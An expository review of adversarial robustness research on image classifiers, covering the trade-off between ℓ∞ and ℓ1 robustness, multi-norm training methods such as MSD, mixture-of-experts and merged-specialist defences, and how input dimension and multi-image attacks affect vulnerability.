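On CIFAR-10, networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations mostly fail under ℓ1 perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained against both resists each kind less well than a network trained against that kind alone. They also proved that, in one simple classification problem, no classifier can resist both.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

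The problem comes from Tsipras and colleagues and has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers rather than an image. The number x₀ is a strong feature, which equals the class label y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features. Each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

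With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, so a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is also 97.7%, a classifier that uses only the weak features is as accurate on unperturbed inputs as one that uses only the strong feature.

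An attacker needs very different changes to defeat these two classifiers. The attacker can reverse the strong feature by changing one number by 2, but to reverse the weak features must change each of them by 2η, or 0.04, which moves its mean from 0.02 to −0.02.

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All 10,000 weak features by 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 | 400 |

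An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can therefore reverse all the weak features, but it hardly moves the strong one. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but applied to the weak features it lowers their sum only from an average of 200 to 198. The contrast grows with the number of weak features, d, because the change that reverses them has an ℓ∞ size proportional to 1/√d and an ℓ1 size proportional to √d.

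| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.04 | ℓ1 budget 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### Why no classifier does better

Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier, including one that combines the two kinds of feature, has an average error of at least 1/2 when the ℓ∞ budget is 2η and the ℓ1 budget is 2.

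The proof depends on inputs whose features point to different classes, such as a strong feature that looks like class +1 and weak features that look like class −1. An ℓ∞ attacker produces such an input by starting from class +1 and reversing the weak features. An ℓ1 attacker produces one by starting from class −1 and reversing the strong feature. Both sets of inputs have the same distribution, so a classifier can't determine the original class, and whichever class it predicts will be wrong for one of the two attackers.

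Let a be the probability that the classifier predicts +1 on these inputs, and b the probability that it predicts +1 on the opposite mixture, with the strong feature from class −1 and the weak features from class +1. The ℓ∞ attacker turns class +1 into the mixture with probability a and class −1 into the mixture with probability b, which gives

accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½a + ½(1 − b).

The ℓ1 attacker does the reverse, so

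accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½b + ½(1 − a).

The two accuracies add up to 1 whatever a and b are, so their average is 50%, no better than guessing. Other attacks within the same budgets may lower the accuracies further, so 50% is an upper limit on the average. Union accuracy can never exceed the average, so it is also at most 50%.

The result doesn't depend on the probability p₀. Even if the strong feature always equals the label, so that a classifier can be perfect on unperturbed inputs, the limit under attack is still 50%. Demontis and colleagues had earlier shown this kind of trade-off for linear classifiers. The newer proof covers every function of the inputs, so a bigger network or more training data wouldn't help.

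A similar limit applies to ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. In this version the numbers sit on a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Its value now varies around 1 or −1, and the weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so a classifier that doesn't know where to look can't pick it out. The classifier could ignore all N positions and rely on the weak features elsewhere, but then it is vulnerable to ℓ∞ noise. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh calculate that one classifier can have less than 10% error under noise and another less than 10% under shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

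### What the proof needs, and whether images provide it

The budgets have to be large enough to reverse each group of features completely. Tramèr and Boneh give an example, with the same α and p₀ and at least 200 weak features, in which the ℓ∞ budget is 1.5η instead of 2η. Although they also raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3, a classifier with at least 65% union accuracy now exists. It predicts the sign of

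3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d).

When the strong feature is correct, the expression averages 7 in the direction of the label: 3 from the strong feature and 4 from the weak ones. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower the weak part by 6. The ℓ1 attacker can turn the 3 into −3, which also lowers the total by 6. Pushing x₀ further does no more damage because the classifier uses only its sign, and the rest of the ℓ1 budget has almost no effect on the weak features. Under either attack, the total still averages about 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so its sign is correct about two thirds of the time. With the original ℓ∞ budget, the attacker could lower the total by 8, to an average of −1. Cutting the ℓ∞ budget by a quarter is therefore enough to remove the impossibility.

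The proof also needs the strong and weak features to be independent within each class. Otherwise the reversed features might not match the rest of the input, and a classifier could use the mismatch to identify what the attacker changed. Outlines, colours and textures vary together in photographs, so I doubt that this condition holds even approximately. Some trade-off can still remain without exact independence.

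The most important assumption is that the problem contains no other useful features. If an input also had a feature that neither attacker could change within its budget, a classifier could rely on that feature alone. Photographs appear to contain such features. Researchers choose budgets at which a person should still recognise the object, and if people do recognise it under both kinds of attack, then both leave enough information to identify the class.

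The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a trade-off is unavoidable for images. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They hypothesise that current networks learn superficial statistics of images that share some properties with these simple features. Testing this requires experiments on trained networks.

### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training in two ways, both of which involve attacking each training image once for every perturbation type. To improve average accuracy, they train the network on all the resulting images and minimise the mean loss. To improve union accuracy, they train only on the version of each image with the highest loss. The compute needed for either method grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

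They compared these networks with specialists, meaning networks of the same design trained on one perturbation type. The MNIST results below are for 1,000 test images.

| MNIST network trained on | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 10 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| All three, average loss | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
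| All three, worst loss | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

If training on several perturbation types involved no trade-off, one network could match each specialist on the norm that specialist was trained on. If the network's failures under different norms also overlapped as much as possible, its union accuracy, meaning its accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm, would equal the weakest specialist's accuracy on its own norm, 71.8%. The worst-loss network's union accuracy is 19.4 points lower than that, though still far higher than any specialist's.

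On CIFAR-10 they used only two norms, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8.

| CIFAR-10 network trained on | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ1, 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

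The corresponding ceiling is 66.2%, so the shortfall is 5.1 points. A union accuracy of 61.1% on a ten-class problem, where guessing gives 10%, is also good evidence that a classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes of these sizes, unlike in the theorem. There is still a moderate loss of accuracy, which was about the same for noise combined with rotations and shifts.

Some of this loss of accuracy may come from the training method. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two types of perturbation reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they lost accuracy only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks. They also describe a better solution that the network trained on noise and rotation missed, although no trade-off in the data ruled it out. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black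 pixels at its edges, so a classifier could check for these to decide whether to pass the image to a model specialised for rotation or one specialised for noise. This would give the best possible average accuracy, though not necessarily the best union accuracy.

### How gradient masking lowered the MNIST result

The union accuracy of about 50% on MNIST is partly due to the failure of the attacks used in training. Tramèr and Boneh found that the networks trained on all three norms had learned the same thresholding filters as the network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, and these filters keep gradient-based attacks from finding larger changes.

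The worst-loss network had similar accuracy under the three kinds of attack used in its training, with 71.7% under ℓ∞ projected gradient descent, 72.1% under the paper's gradient attack for ℓ1, and 75.7% under ℓ2 projected gradient descent. Adding other attacks to the evaluation, including some that use only the predicted class, lowered the ℓ1 figure to 62.6% and the ℓ2 figure to 56.0%. The training procedure didn't penalise weaknesses that its own attacks failed to find.

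Under projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget, the model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks scored 78.1%, and the model trained only against ℓ2 attacks scored 74.7%. Under all the ℓ2 attacks together, they scored 11.3% and 71.8%. Thresholding would therefore have lowered the ℓ2 model's training loss, and that model became robust only because its training happened to settle on a different solution. Once training also includes ℓ∞ attacks, thresholding does improve robustness under ℓ∞, but it only appears to do so under the other norms.

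A method that avoided the masked solution might do much better with the same network and budgets, so the 19.4-point shortfall can't be read as the size of an unavoidable trade-off.

### Multi steepest descent

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed such a method. With the average-loss and worst-loss methods, each attack runs from start to finish under one norm. In multi steepest descent (MSD), the attacker compares the norms at every step:

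1. Start with no perturbation, δ = 0, and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
2. Make one candidate for each norm by taking that norm's usual gradient step. For ℓ1, the step moves only a few values with large derivatives.
3. Project each candidate back into the budget for its own norm.
4. Compute the loss for each candidate and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.
5. Repeat from the new δ, for 100 rounds on MNIST or 50 on CIFAR-10, then train the network on x + δ with the original label.

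In symbols, with v_p for the step under norm p and Π_p for the projection into its budget, each round computes

δ_p = Π_p( δ + v_p(δ) ) for p = ∞, 2 and 1,

and replaces δ by whichever δ_p gives the highest loss.

The attack can take several ℓ∞ steps, then an ℓ1 step, and continue from there, which three separate attacks can't do. The projection keeps the final perturbation within at least one of the three budgets. MSD therefore trains against the union of the three perturbation sets, not against attacks that add a full ℓ1 change to a full ℓ∞ change.

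Maini and colleagues tested all the methods on 1,000 images from each dataset, using a wide range of attacks with and without gradients, most with ten random restarts. The specialists row gives each specialist's accuracy under the norm it was trained on.

| Dataset and training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3, 2, 10), specialists | 90.3% | 69.2% | 70.0% | – |
| MNIST, average loss | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
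| MNIST, worst loss | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.03, 0.5, 12), specialists | 50.7% | 61.6% | 7.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, average loss | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, worst loss | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

On MNIST, the MSD network is more robust than the worst-loss network under every norm, so it does more than trade robustness under one norm for robustness under another. Its first layer also has fewer thresholding filters, which fits the view that masking had limited the earlier networks' robustness. It comes within 1.3 points of the ℓ2 specialist and 5 points of the ℓ1 specialist, but is 27.6 points behind the ℓ∞ specialist. We would expect such a large gap if much of the ℓ∞ specialist's robustness comes from thresholding, because a network without the thresholds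 would lose that robustness.

The CIFAR-10 improvement looks more like better balance across the norms. Compared with the average-loss network, the MSD network loses 0.7 points of accuracy under ℓ2 and 1 point under ℓ1 but gains 5.5 points under ℓ∞. Union accuracy rises by 6.4 points because ℓ∞ was the weakest norm.

MSD was also easier to tune. In a search over training settings on MNIST, the worst-loss method exceeded 40% union accuracy in about a tenth of the settings, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. The older methods performed best only after Maini and colleagues adjusted the training budgets by hand, for example by reducing the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 0.3.

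Their direct comparison with the 2019 networks is less reliable. Under attacks meant to match the earlier tests, the MSD network scored 65.2% on MNIST, compared with 52.4% for the earlier network. An MSD network trained for the two CIFAR-10 norms scored 63.2%, compared with 61.1%. Maini and colleagues ran these attacks without multiple restarts because they had found no mention of restarts in the earlier work. But Tramèr and Boneh report using 40 restarts for their main gradient attacks on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, so the MSD networks may have faced weaker tests. The MSD network is probably still ahead on MNIST, since it scored 58.4% in the tougher test with restarts. The CIFAR-10 lead is only 21 images out of 1,000 and could easily disappear.

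### Several sets of weights in one network

The average-loss, worst-loss and MSD methods all train a single set of weights to resist perturbations in every norm. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead uses a mixture of experts, a network with several versions of some layers and a small router that selects one version for each input.

Training the experts separately would be expensive, so they start with only two specialists, one for ℓ1 and one for ℓ∞, and connect their weights θ₁ and θ₂ by a curve:

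φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

Every point on the curve is a complete set of weights. Zhang and Wang keep the two ends fixed and adjust ω, using MSD as the attack, so that networks all along the curve resist attacks in all three norms. On CIFAR-100, networks near each end are most robust to attacks in that end's norm, and ℓ2 accuracy is highest at two points in between.

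They consider only networks on the curve whose lowest accuracy across the three norms is within two points of the highest such value. From these they choose four networks, the most accurate on clean images and the most accurate under each norm. Each of the three layers most sensitive to attack gets four versions, called experts, one from each chosen network. The other layers are shared. They then fine-tune the experts and routers on clean and perturbed images.

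The experiments used a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a small image transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation budgets for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-100, and 4/255, 2 and 75 on ImageNet-100. ERMC is an earlier method that uses one network from such a curve.

| Dataset and method | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
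| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72% | 17.63% | 33.16% | 24.85% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65% | 18.32% | 35.90% | 17.42% | 15.86% |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 19.71% | 36.48% | 28.40% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90% | 38.20% | 49.80% | 62.10% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22% | 40.46% | 50.68% | 42.18% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 41.96% | 54.34% | 67.62% | 39.65% |

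Every column improves, which suggests that letting different inputs use different weights makes the compromise less severe. However, an attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert misclassify the image. Accuracy under this attack was 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100.

Both figures are below the reported union accuracies, which come from AutoAttack. A union over the three norms includes every ℓ∞ change within the budget. If the router attack used the same ℓ∞ budget and the figures refer to the whole network, true union accuracy is therefore at most 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-100 network would then be slightly below MSD's 15.21%, and the ImageNet-100 network's lead over MSD would shrink from 3.8 points to at most 2.3.

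The same experiment shows that standard attacks can give misleading results for this design. When Zhang and Wang widened the tolerance from two points to ten to admit more specialised experts, ℓ∞ accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100 rose from 41.96% to 47.53%, but accuracy under the router attack fell from 38.18% to 15.67%. Robustness scores for a defence with a router are therefore unreliable unless the evaluation includes an attack that targets the router.

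### Averaging specialists during training

Another way to use specialists is to merge them into one network of ordinary size. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains two or three copies of a network side by side, each on its own task: clean images, ℓ∞ changes or ℓ2 changes. Throughout training, it maintains a global network whose weights are a slowly moving average of the copies' weights. After 75 of the 120 epochs, it starts periodically copying the global weights back into the specialists to keep them similar enough to average.

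Wang and colleagues report what they call union robustness, but they define it as the mean of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. This is an average accuracy, and it doesn't include ℓ1, so it isn't comparable with the union figures for MSD or Robust CurveMoE. One of the averages is also wrong by their own definition: for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 they give 33.84%, whereas the two accuracies, 24.23% and 38.25%, have a mean of 31.24%. The separate accuracies under AutoAttack are more useful. These are the CIFAR-10 results at the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets:

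| Network and training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary ℓ∞ training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% |
| ResNet-18, MSD | 82.91% | 46.08% | 58.97% |
| ResNet-18, merged clean and ℓ∞ | 89.09% | 46.07% | 58.11% |
| ResNet-18, merged ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% |
| ResNet-18, merged clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% |
| WRN-32-10, MSD | 86.27% | 46.65% | 67.12% |
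| WRN-32-10, merged ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% |

For the ResNet-18, merging ℓ∞ and ℓ2 specialists raises ℓ2 accuracy by 6.1 points over MSD and leaves ℓ∞ accuracy almost unchanged. Since union accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two, the gain in true union accuracy could be very small. For the larger WRN-32-10, a wide residual network, merging raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 6.6 points, so union accuracy is more likely to improve.

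The merged networks also provide a fairly clean test of whether ℓ2 robustness reduces ℓ∞ robustness. Replacing the ResNet-18 specialist for clean images with one for ℓ2 lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.15 points but doesn't lower ℓ∞ accuracy, which goes from 46.07% to 46.24%. With three specialists, ℓ∞ accuracy falls to 43.23%, so merging more tasks can still reduce it. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 are also an easy pair, since ordinary ℓ∞ training already gives substantial ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10. The theorem concerns ℓ∞ and ℓ1, which Wang and colleagues don't test in these comparisons.

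### Has the trade-off shrunk?

Measuring a trade-off requires comparing a network trained on several norms with specialists trained on one norm each, using the same attacks and budgets for all of them. The experiments by Maini and colleagues come closest to this. For each norm, we found the best accuracy that any of their networks reached, and the ceiling in the table is the lowest of these figures. It comes from ℓ2 on MNIST and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

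| Dataset | Ceiling | Better of average and worst loss | MSD | Shortfall before MSD | With MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 69.2% | 42.1% | 58.4% | 27.1 points | 10.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 40.6% | 47.0% | 10.1 points | 3.7 points |

On MNIST the trade-off shrank because MSD removed some of the gradient masking and improved on the worst-loss method under every norm. On CIFAR-10 most of the progress came from better balance between norms. The remaining shortfall is small and arises partly because the network fails on different images under different norms. The ℓ1 specialist on CIFAR-10 failed, scoring 69.1% under the ℓ1 gradient attack but 7.9% under all the ℓ1 attacks together, so these tests cannot establish how much ℓ1 robustness the MSD network lost.

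The evidence since then is harder to interpret. Zhang and Wang improve on MSD under all three norms, which better balance alone wouldn't achieve, but the router attack puts the CIFAR-100 gain in doubt. They also give no results for specialists in their main comparison. Wang and colleagues provide a rough substitute, a WRN-32-10 with ordinary ℓ∞ training that scored 25.64% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the slightly smaller network that Zhang and Wang trained for all three norms scored 19.71%. The training procedures differ, so the 5.9-point gap is only weak evidence that resisting ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes as well still lowers ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-100 by several points.

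## How many input dimensions an attack needs and how many outputs it can control

The attackers described so far could change any value in the image and needed only one wrong prediction to succeed. In practice, an attacker may be able to change only some of these values, or may want to control several predictions at once. When access is limited, a linear classifier gives a surprisingly good estimate of the budget the attacker needs.

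### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score w · x + b, where w holds one weight for each of the d numbers in the image x. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. The best attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε gives every term the same sign, which changes the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) in total. If every weight has size m, this change is εmd.

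If random noise instead moves each number up or down by ε, most of the terms cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of εm√d. The attack therefore moves the score √d times as far as typical noise does, which is 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times as far for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph.

With a budget ε in any ℓp norm, the most an attacker can change the score is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖w‖_q = (|w₁|^q + … + |w_d|^q)^(1/q). The exponent q is 1 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and infinite for ℓ1, where ‖w‖_q is the largest absolute weight. The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is then

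|w · x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

### Larger images and larger gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from the linear case that vulnerability should grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that this assumes the size of the weights is fixed. Designers normally start training with random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d, because otherwise the signals would grow or shrink from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, and the total change an ℓ∞ attacker can make to the output is proportional to ε√d.

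They prove that the same growth holds for deep networks, with the input gradient in place of w. The sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss grows as √d, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The Euclidean length of the gradient doesn't grow, so to first order a fixed ℓ2 budget does no more damage to a large image than to a small one. But a fixed ℓ2 budget changes each pixel less as the image grows. If the typical change per pixel stays the same, the ℓp budget has to grow as d^(1/p), and the damage then grows as √d under every norm.

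The proof assumes that the network's units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, and that about half of them output zero, independently of the weights. It also assumes that the weights average zero, have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and are uncorrelated with each other. For norms other than ℓ2, every input must also connect to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, which is nearly true of convolutional networks. Standard random weights satisfy these conditions well, but training introduces correlations that break them. The theorem also excludes residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so it doesn't cover the ResNets used in most of the experiments below.

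Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many input values as the originals, so the theory predicts a sum of absolute derivatives eight times as large. After ordinary training, the sum grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

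The enlarged images contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. A classifier could average each block of 64 copies and then classify the result as it would the small image. Each copy would have 1/64 of the original pixel's weight, and an ℓ∞ attacker would gain nothing from the enlargement. Adversarial training moved the networks towards this solution. It slowed the growth of vulnerability with image size and eventually stopped it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. Shrinking real photographs does not appear to be a good defence either. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training achieved a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on 256-pixel images than on smaller versions.

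The attacks in the image-size experiment changed each value by at most 0.08% of its range. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 3.1%, nearly 40 times larger, so the close fit between gradients and vulnerability may not hold at that budget.

### When the attacker can change only some of the values

A larger image changes the network as well as the attack. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), kept the network fixed and restricted the attacker to a subspace V of the input space X. In the main version, the attacker can change only a random selection of the numbers in the image. If it can change a quarter of them, dim V / dim X is 1/4.

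In a linear classifier, only the weights on the available numbers can help the attacker. Let w_V be the list of those weights. The smallest successful budget is then |w · x + b| / ‖w_V‖_q. A random selection contains, on average, a share dim V / dim X of the total |w₁|^q + … + |w_d|^q. Taking the q-th root gives

‖w_V‖_q ≈ (dim V / dim X)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q.

The attacker's success should therefore depend on the budget and the number of dimensions only through the product ε(dim V / dim X)^(1/q).

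Suppose a classifier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the score is 1. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change all 100 inputs needs ε = 1 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.1. One who can change only 25 needs 1 / (25 × 0.1) = 0.4, four times as much. Under ℓ2, the weight vector has length 1 for all 100 inputs and 0.5 for 25 of them, so the required budget only doubles, from 1 to 2. It grows less than under ℓ∞ because an ℓ2 attacker with a given budget can change each input more when changing fewer of them.

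Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction with projected gradient descent on a small MNIST network, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, choosing a new random subspace for every image. For each number of dimensions, they plotted the share of images misclassified against the budget. The curves were far apart, but they almost coincided once the budgets were multiplied by dim V / dim X for ℓ∞ or by its square root for ℓ2. This is a remarkably good fit for a formula derived from a linear classifier, and they note that it supports local linearity as an explanation of adversarial examples. The result fits less obviously with a bound derived from the geometry of high-dimensional data, which does not depend on dim V for these two norms. However, Shafahi and colleagues, who derived the bound, meant it to show that adversarial examples are common, not to predict a success rate.

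Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate the success of a restricted attack from that of an unrestricted one. If an attacker can change 50 of a system's 500 inputs by up to 0.01 each, success should be about the same as for an attacker who can change all 500 by up to 0.001. In the ImageNet experiment, success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions, because standard networks fail at very small ℓ∞ budgets.

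Godfrey and colleagues suggest that an attack on d dimensions of a larger input is effectively equivalent to a full attack on a d-dimensional input. This is true only if the two networks' weights are the same size. Restricting an ℓ∞ attack to a quarter of the inputs cuts its effect to a quarter. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' argument, a new network with a quarter of the inputs would start with weights twice as large, so a full attack on it would have half the original effect.

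### The exception for ℓ1, and chosen subspaces

For ℓ1, 1/q is zero, so the formula predicts that the number of available dimensions makes no difference. This holds in the example with equal weights, where an ℓ1 budget of 10 is enough with either 100 or 25 inputs. But real weights vary, and an ℓ1 attacker relies on the largest ones. A random selection of dimensions may miss them, so the largest weight it includes is not a fixed fraction of the largest weight overall.

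Godfrey and colleagues estimate the loss by treating the weights as draws from a normal distribution. The ℓ1 column below applies their estimate to an ImageNet photograph, and the other columns follow from the formula. Each entry is the budget the attacker needs, as a multiple of what they would need with full access.

| Share of values available | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
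| 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.13 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 10 | 1.32 |

On MNIST, the estimate worked fairly well for the smallest selections but overcorrected for medium-sized ones. The ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are less informative, because measured success fell at the largest budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so success must have fallen because the attack failed to find perturbations that work.

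All these results are averages over random selections. If a classifier put all its weight on 25 of 100 input dimensions, an attacker with access to those 25 would need no extra budget, while an attacker with access only to the other 75 could do nothing. Real attackers may well know which dimensions matter. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) derive lower bounds on the share of images that an attack within any given subspace can fool, for two-class classifiers. Their theory includes one-dimensional subspaces, where every image has to move along the same line. Researchers call such a shared perturbation universal. Universal perturbations exist, so an attacker doesn't always need to adapt the change to each image.

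### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation usually only has to cause errors. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) sets a much harder task, where one perturbation P must make the classifier assign each of n images to a separately chosen class. For example, the same P might have to get a cat classified as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur.

The method is ordinary gradient descent on an average loss. For images X₁ to X_n with target classes c₁ to c_n, the attacker minimises

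L(P) = −(1/n) [ log p(c₁ | X₁ + P) + … + log p(c_n | X_n + P) ],

where p(c | X) is the probability that the network gives to class c for image X. Each step computes the gradient for every image and averages the results, so P moves in a direction that helps the batch as a whole. Fort used a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and targets drawn at random from the thousand ImageNet classes.

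In batches of up to about 160 images, 200 steps sent every image to its target. Larger batches gave more successes in total, but some images failed. Fort suggests that the optimiser concentrates on the easier images in a large batch. The loss also keeps falling as confidence rises on images that have already reached their targets. About 160 is therefore what this method achieved in 200 steps, and a better method might control more images.

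Fort didn't limit the size of these perturbations, but recorded it as the optimisation went on. Even at the highest resolution, the largest change to a pixel value was well above the usual limit of 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show how many images an attacker could control within that limit. The networks also had no adversarial training, so the results provide little evidence about robust classifiers.

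To test the effect of resolution, Fort reduced the images to r by r pixels, added a perturbation at that resolution and enlarged the result for the network. At higher resolutions the attack controlled more images with a smaller ℓ∞ change, while the final ℓ2 size stayed roughly the same. Fort judged by eye that the number of images controlled grew with the logarithm of r. The number of values the attacker can set grows much faster, as r², so it can't be the only limit on how many images the attack controls.

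Combining networks made the attack harder. Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and averaged the scores of some or all of them. With 128 images and 500 steps, the attack controlled fewer images as Fort averaged more networks. A ResNet50 that had memorised randomly reassigned CIFAR-10 labels was easier to attack than one trained on the true labels, and the attacker could control more images at once. Starting from random noise instead of photographs made no visible difference, so the attack doesn't need images with recognisable content.

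### Does this count the regions around an image?

Fort uses the number of controllable images to estimate how many separate regions surround a typical image, where a region is a set of nearby inputs that the network confidently assigns to one class. Suppose there are N regions around each image and C classes. If a perturbation moves every image into some region, and the class of each region is random and independent of the others, the chance that all n images reach their targets is (1/C)ⁿ. With N regions to try, the expected number of successes is N / Cⁿ. This reaches 1 when

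N ≈ Cⁿ.

With a thousand classes, N is about 10³⁰⁰ for 100 images and about 10⁴⁸⁰ for 160. Fort concludes that no defence could work by adding every such region to the training data.

The estimate holds only if the images respond independently to the same perturbation. Fort tested this by replacing 64 different images with 64 copies of one image, each with its own random noise. When the noise was weak, the attack couldn't send the copies to 64 different classes. It succeeded as often as with 64 different images only when the standard deviation of the noise reached about 0.3, and by then the network no longer recognised the original class. Nearby images clearly don't respond independently. The test can't establish that different photographs do, because it uses them as the standard of comparison.

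A more serious problem is that N regions around each image allow many more than N different outcomes. Suppose a two-class classifier's prediction near the first image depends only on whether pixel 1 gets brighter or darker, near the second image only on pixel 2, and so on for n images. One perturbation of these n pixels can then give the images any of the 2ⁿ possible lists of labels. The formula would put 2ⁿ regions around each image, even though there are only two. The formula fails because two perturbations can move one image into the same region but another into different regions.

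A network that is roughly linear around each image, with a different gradient for each, would behave similarly. It would also fail to separate slightly noisy copies of one image, since their gradients would be nearly the same. The multi-attack results are therefore compatible with far fewer regions than 10³⁰⁰, and I wouldn't treat Fort's number as a measurement. Fort calls the model a toy theory and asks for a more rigorous one. The number of regions is also a different quantity from the size of a perceptual manifold, which is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence.

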